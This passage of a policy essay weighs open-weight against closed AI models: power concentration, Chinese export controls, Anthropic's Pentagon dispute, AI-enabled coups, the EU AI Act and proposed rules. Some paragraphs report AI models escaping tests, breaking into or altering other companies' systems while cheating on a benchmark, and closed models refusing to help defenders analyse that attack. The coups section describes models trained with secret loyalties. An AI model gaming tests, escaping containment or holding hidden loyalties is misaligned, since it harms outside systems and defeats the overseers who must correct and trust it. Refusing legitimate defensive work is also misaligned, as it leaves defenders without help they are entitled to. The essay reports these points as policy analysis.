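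Seger also separates four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in decisions about it. Publishing weights clearly helps with the first two but does much less for the others, since Moonshot AI can publish a model that anyone may adapt and still decide alone what to train next.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) emphasizes who makes the decisions. He writes that a company that controls access to the best technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". Open weights answer this objection well for models that developers have already published, because users no longer need the company's approval.

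Who can run copies of an open-weight model depends on its size. Companies, universities and governments can run one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but households can't.

There is some evidence that competition from open weights changes what companies do. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then published R1 a month later under the much looser MIT licence. Baidu published weights in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the looser licences partly to competitive pressure.

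Competition has lowered prices less for closed models. In August 2026 their median price was nearly six times that of hosted open-weight models. Customers who pay that much evidently don't regard the two as equivalent, so providers of closed models still have considerable freedom to set terms.

### The largest owners of computers gain most

Publishing a model gives everyone the same weights, but those with more chips can do more with them. If each copy needs eight chips, a university with 80 chips can run ten copies at once, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500. The company can therefore use the model to search for new drugs, write software or produce political messages on a far larger scale than the university can.

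*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that companies use "open" in confusing ways that often reflect marketing more than technology. A later paper, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, grants that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argues that claims about openness often distract from how concentrated the industry is. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds that the computing power and data needed for competitive open models remain scarce and prohibitively expensive.

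Some companies that own or sell computing power support open weights. According to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell were among more than 25 companies that signed a letter in July 2026 opposing a ban on open weights. These companies sell chips, cloud services and servers, and can expect more business when anyone can run a good model. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, publishes its Qwen models for a similar reason. When Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its main language model, Alibaba earned nothing from the download, but it may gain cloud customers across Southeast Asia.

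As this objection shows, open weights don't make people equal, but they do limit what a provider can dictate. The university with ten copies is far weaker than the company, yet the company can't take those copies away or forbid a study it dislikes. Open weights therefore spread the power to refuse a provider's terms, inspect a model and leave a provider much more widely than the power to act on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from Big Tech?* similarly rejects both the view that concentration is inevitable and that open source will end it.

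### The strongest models stay closed

Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed one. That delay matters very little to a clinic that copies drug names from letters, but it may matter a great deal to a bank that has to find flaws in its software before criminals do. The bank then has to accept the terms of whoever sells the better model.

Some of the strongest models may never be sold. Anthropic argues in its position on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. That danger would be the same whether or not Chinese companies published their other models. Anthropic competes with those companies, but the argument applies equally to a model an American company trains in secret for its own government.

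### What if Chinese developers stop publishing?

The Chinese government has had good reasons to support open weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) explain that publishing weights helps make up for a shortage of computing power that Chinese AI founders say leaves the country about two years behind the United States. It also gives Chinese chipmakers common models to design for. But the government also worries about security. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for both open source and control in a July 2026 speech.

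Ten days before that speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang expected a three-level system in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for leading ones, and could use the most sensitive ones only inside China.

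On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies leading foundation models and advanced agents as the main targets. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban all exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules.

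AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through apps, websites and APIs. Foreign customers could therefore still send requests to a Chinese company's servers even if they could no longer get the weights of its next model. The distinction makes sense for Beijing, which can order a Chinese company to close a foreign account but can't recall a file from a foreign computer. Users, however, would lose most of the benefits of open weights.

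The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, so it is not a ban on open weights. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the American security think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri saw a potential shift in China's long support for open weights. Moonshot AI nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments. The release is good evidence that publishing weights was still possible in early November, but not that it will remain possible under the final rules.

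In early December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days further behind the closed models than China's Kimi was. If Chinese releases stopped, users could keep the models they already had, including Kimi, until an American or European developer published something better. However, the remaining developers would face less pressure to publish their best work.

This would affect governments too. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by consensusdrift, an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China lists 50 language model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from existing open weights, 17 from scratch and four do both. More than half of those 40 therefore depend at least partly on another developer's release. A government with good engineers can keep improving an old base model, but it will probably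 want a newer one eventually.

Customers can also become dependent on the services around a model. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies once used to enter foreign telephone markets. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. Huawei now sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. A customer there could take the same weights to another host, which Ethiopia couldn't do with its telephone network. But moving would be slow and expensive if Huawei also supplied the servers, software and engineers.

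### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that controls a model can refuse a government as well as a private customer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

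Those negotiations failed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 27 February 2026 the defence secretary publicly ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department chose a rarely used security law, although Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

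The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation, and on 27 August she set it aside. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without proper process. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing work with its Mythos model, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

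An appeals court in Washington left the other designation in place. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend it, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's finding of "ample support" for the label. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the label restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

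The dispute shows that a provider can refuse a very powerful customer, since Anthropic never gave up its two limits. It also shows that a government can make refusal expensive. Other AI companies now know that insisting on such limits could cost them business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, but a small supplier might not be able to.

Supporters of the Pentagon don't think a company should have this power. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters did not elect Anthropic to set military policy, and Thayer's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict what contractors may use. The law on AI surveillance may also lag behind what AI can do, in which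 case a company's refusal could protect people before legislators act.

If the Pentagon had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it would not have needed to negotiate with the developer. Only the law, the courts or the people who received the orders could have limited how it used the model. So for someone who fears their own government, open weights remove a company that might hand over their conversations, but also one that might refuse to help the government watch them.

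### When a government restricts a model

In early June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the department had removed them by 9 July. According to a Lawfare article, the United States had previously controlled the chips used to train AI but never a model. An order to one company could affect foreign customers who had broken no rule.

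The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to the controls. The controls could plausibly explain the timing and marketing, but the developers must have started work on the models well before then.

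Governments can also put pressure on people who use open weights. According to Semafor, Washington could designate Chinese open-weight models as a supply-chain risk. The models would still run, but companies that do business with the US government would have to limit their use of them. A hobbyist could ignore such a rule much more easily than a hospital with federal contracts.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

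In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Coups have failed because enough of these helpers refused. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

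The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would appear to serve the government or the public until that loyalty was needed. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion, and use them before others could respond.

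Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument concerns AI systems more capable and more widely deployed than those of 2025. It depends on armies giving AI control of real weapons and on the group hiding its plans from colleagues. But the basic point about cooperation is convincing because it is based on how past coups failed. It also makes Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons more important, since weapons that need no soldiers would remove one of the oldest obstacles to a coup. The same argument is also a reason to watch Anthropic, whose own staff control a very capable model.

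Davidson and colleagues propose sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, auditing for secret loyalties, and setting rules against using AI for coups.

### Would widely held weaker models be a check?

Open weights could help people resist a seizure of power. Journalists could use them to search leaked documents without alerting a company that might be involved. Opposition parties could use them to protect their computers, and courts could use them to check official claims. All of them would still have access to the models if the government took over the cloud providers.

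A weaker open-weight model would be much less useful against someone who already controlled armed drones or the electricity supply. If a group needs only a few weeks with a uniquely capable system, an open-weight model that matches it three months later also arrives too late. Faster progress makes this worse, because the same lag then means a larger difference in ability. Open weights also offer little protection against secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine a published model but not the one a company uses internally.

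Others fear that wide access strengthens many small attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year one in 100,000 people with access to a dangerous model would use it for a serious attack. There would be about one attack a century if 1,000 people had access, and about 100 a year if ten million did.

Checking a coup requires far fewer people to have strong models than publishing the weights would reach. If ten independent organisations had equally strong models, and each had a 30% chance of discovering and exposing a plot in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. Adding millions more could raise that by less than three percentage points. For the most dangerous capabilities, this favours giving access to rival companies, legislatures, courts and universities over publishing the weights.

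The weakness of that plan is that somebody has to choose the ten. A government preparing to abuse its power would leave out its critics, or threaten all ten at once, in which case their chances of exposing it would no longer be independent. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can put on one of them. Nobody has to approve the people who hold open-weight models, so these models are a useful reserve even when they are weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours what it calls responsible openness, along with investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society for misuse. One way to follow that approach would be to publish models that add little for attackers and share the most dangerous ones among organisations that don't all answer to the same government. This would keep some protection against both dangers.

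## What law and public oversight can reach

A government that wants to limit the most dangerous models to a few chosen organisations has to act before their weights are released, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Courts and regulators can act against a cloud provider for as long as it sells its service. With open weights, rules have to apply either to the developer before release or to other companies afterwards, and both options leave gaps.

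### Where a rule can take hold

A regulator of a closed cloud model deals mainly with one company. It can require the provider to test the model before launch, keep logs, report serious incidents, check who its customers are and fix faults by a deadline. The provider can apply a new rule to all its customers at once. But the regulator has little power over providers abroad, and none over misuse that a provider doesn't notice. Courts can also order the provider to hand over the logs that make these rules enforceable.

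With open weights, the duties fall on several different companies and people.

| Who has to obey | What a rule can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Tests, safeguards, a delay or no release | Copies already published, and changes that users make |
| Sites that distribute weights | Removing a model | Copies on private machines and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies that run the model for customers | Filters, logs and incident reports | People who run the model themselves |
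| Cloud companies that rent out empty servers | Identity checks | What the customer's model writes |
| Hardware sellers | Export licences for data-centre chips | Computers already sold, and most home computers |
| The user | Obeying the laws on fraud, hacking and abuse imagery | People whom the police never identify |

Removing an open-weight model from a website prevents people from getting copies only if it happens very quickly. The 4-bit weights of GLM-5.3 take up 160 GB, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about three and a half hours. A site that removed the model after a day would be too late to stop anyone who had started downloading it when it was posted.

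Laws against harmful acts apply whether the user rented the model or ran it locally. American prosecutors could charge the Wisconsin man who made abuse images with Stable Diffusion, although they needed Instagram's report to find him. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce such images. Banning possession is reasonable for a tool with no lawful purpose, but it would not work for GLM-5.3, because a hospital's security staff may have the same file as the person attacking the hospital.

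### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The duties cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese and American companies.

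These developers must write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from only the first two duties. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict who may use the model or for what purpose. GLM-5.3's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but a developer that writes its own licence, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, has to check that it qualifies.

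Open-weight developers lose the exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. If Amazon trained Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 in 2025, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

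6 × 55 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵,

just above the limit.

Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, but under the guidelines this usually happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 270,000 times the computation O'Brien, Casper and colleagues would have needed to teach their filtered model about biological threats. People who only remove a model's refusals will therefore almost never count as its developer.

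The Act also lets the Commission tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A cloud provider can obey by switching the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off the copies on other people's computers.

### American state laws and the federal review

California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same estimate, Ergo would reach only about 12% of California's threshold. Developers above the limit must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law has no general exemption for open weights, but a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it receives no logs from downloaded models. New York's governor signed a similar law in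 December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

At the federal level, the main measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence. The White House then wrote a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who say it covers only closed models, doesn't clearly define which of them count as advanced, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

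Fortune (2026) points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that officials were most worried about. Some open-weight companies weren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open-weight models. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the president a letter asking for the framework to be published, which ARI, one of the groups, posted online as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy is a particular problem for small developers, which can't tell from a leaked summary whether the government expects to see their next model.

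### How far the White House Accord covers open weights

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to appoint the auditors by 31 December.

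Mascellino mentions no separate rule for open weights. Some of the companies publish them, so an auditor could check how Meta or Nvidia tests such a model before release. After release, the company can't monitor the copies, so the auditor has nothing to check. The developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Ergo did not sign.

The accord isn't a law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Outside auditors are still better than none, but a court couldn't enforce a company's promise to listen to them.

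### Export controls before and after publication

The US government used a much stronger power against Anthropic in June 2026. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

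According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had effectively created a licensing system, because it knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. The order was very effective but also very blunt, because American customers who had broken no rule lost access along with everyone else.

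Sending the same letter to Z.ai after it published GLM-5.3 would have changed nothing for people who already had a copy. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not open-weight ones, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

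*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since few companies make them and developers need thousands to train a leading model. Chip controls can slow the development of new models but can't disable models already released. Controls on the weights would have to apply before publication. Just Security warns that they would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse at home.

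### How China balances openness and control

The Chinese government regulates AI services inside the country closely, including their political content, but has let companies publish weights that anyone abroad can use. Webster judged in August 2026 that the government had not decided how to balance openness against security. It could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The releases have also brought Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and put pressure on American competitors' prices.

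Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, the models already have some political training, and a computer that runs the strongest ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Hardware is becoming less of a barrier as people learn to run large models on cheaper machines, but a dissident would still have to spread any message over monitored platforms. Webster thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. The commerce ministry's October draft on AI exports fits this view, since it would restrict some of the strongest technology but make open-source exports easier to license.

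### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that there was no evidence that Moonshot had distilled Claude Mythos.

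Reports then spread that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. According to Lawfare, another option was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

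Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) described a split between the two companies and a group of researchers, startups and advocates of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against broad restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. The number of signatories eventually passed 230, but Anthropic did not sign. The final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Hugging Face, Ollama and DigitalOcean. A ban on hosting or distributing Chinese models could have directly affected all four.

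On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities a public good and argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. He proposed instead to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

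Both sides therefore opposed a general ban and wanted targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They disagreed mainly about who benefits from open release. The letter accepts that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that many people can then find flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic considers it at least as likely that open release helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years.

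That month, OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, closed commercial models then refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used open ones. This is good evidence that closed models can also cause harm and that refusals can hinder defenders. But OpenAI could restrict its models afterwards, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy.

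Commercial interests explain much of the companies' positions. Nvidia and the cloud companies gain business from open models, and Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers among the first 25 signatories all published weights already. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap alternatives could reduce their profits. OpenAI still gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't call for anyone to publish anything.

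Amodei's proposals could benefit Anthropic, though he wrote that protecting it from competition had never been his goal. Controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and large companies can pay for compulsory tests more easily than small ones, though he would exempt less capable models. Anthropic's possible gain is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but it doesn't make the argument about biology wrong. In early August the White House left open models out of its review framework. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to the industry's campaign.

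### Four proposals, applied to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful test for proposed rules because it combined strong hacking ability with safeguards that people could remove cheaply.

| Proposal | What it could have changed in August 2026 | What it would change for a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Release according to test results | Z.ai might have shared the weights only with vetted organisations | Nothing |
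| A longer delay | Defenders would have had more time to fix flaws | Nothing in the copy, but it would find fewer flaws to exploit |
| Public money for safer open models | Users might have had a good alternative | Nothing, unless the owner chose to switch |
| Duties on hosts | Customers who rented the model would have faced filters and logs | Nothing, unless the owner ran it through a host |

Developers could use test results to decide how to release each model. They could publish models that add little risk, add stronger protections to more capable ones, and give the most dangerous only to vetted organisations. The tests would have to measure what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, as OpenAI's did before it released gpt-oss. Otherwise, a model could pass because of safeguards that someone could remove with $1,200 of computing.

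MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no reason to exempt a model from testing because its developer plans to publish it. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor. MacCarthy accepts that tests must be backed by a ban, and argues that the United States could enforce one against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies even if some people broke it. A ban would probably keep most ordinary businesses and some careless criminals from using banned models. It would not stop a foreign group with its own servers, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China and would make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States.

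An American ban on open-weight models might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech, but that ruling may not extend to model weights, because people can't read them the way programmers read source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle writes that the legal status of weights is unclear, but that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections.

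**A longer delay.** Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks after announcing it. A four-month delay would have moved the release to mid-December and given software companies with early access more time to fix flaws, though it would have been too short to prepare a vaccine. It would also have hurt people who had no part in the problem, such as the volunteer who wanted to check her own software and had no place in a vetting programme. A model that started four months behind the closed ones would have been about eight months behind by release. Developers would therefore dislike long delays, because they publish partly to attract attention.

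**Public money for safer open models.** Hedlin proposes that the US government promise a fixed payment to any American developer whose open-weight model meets set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and would own no part of the company. Hedlin estimates this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models for suitable work. He wants the leading closed-model developers to consider selling American open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' answers.

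Public funding is the only one of the four that gives users something better instead of restricting them, and it would reduce their dependence on Chinese releases. A developer that had to meet a safety standard could leave material on biological weapons out of the training data. No attacker would exchange GLM-5.3 for a safer model, though, so public funding can improve what most people run but can't remove the dangerous option.

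**Duties on hosts.** A government could require companies that rent out open-weight models to use classifiers, keep records and report serious misuse, much as large closed providers already do. The added cost depends heavily on the classifier. One that added 24% to the cost of running a model, as Anthropic's early version did, would raise the median price from 53 cents per million tokens to about 66 cents. One as cheap as Anthropic's newer version would add less than a cent.

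Compulsory records would also take away some of the privacy that customers now get from zero retention or protected hardware. Lawmakers could instead require hosts to run filters and briefly report severe cases, but not to store every conversation. Someone who wanted to avoid the filters could still rent an empty server and install GLM-5.3 on it. The cloud company could check that customer's identity, but a criminal who had stolen another company's access key, as in one of Anthropic's cases, would pass the check under the victim's name.
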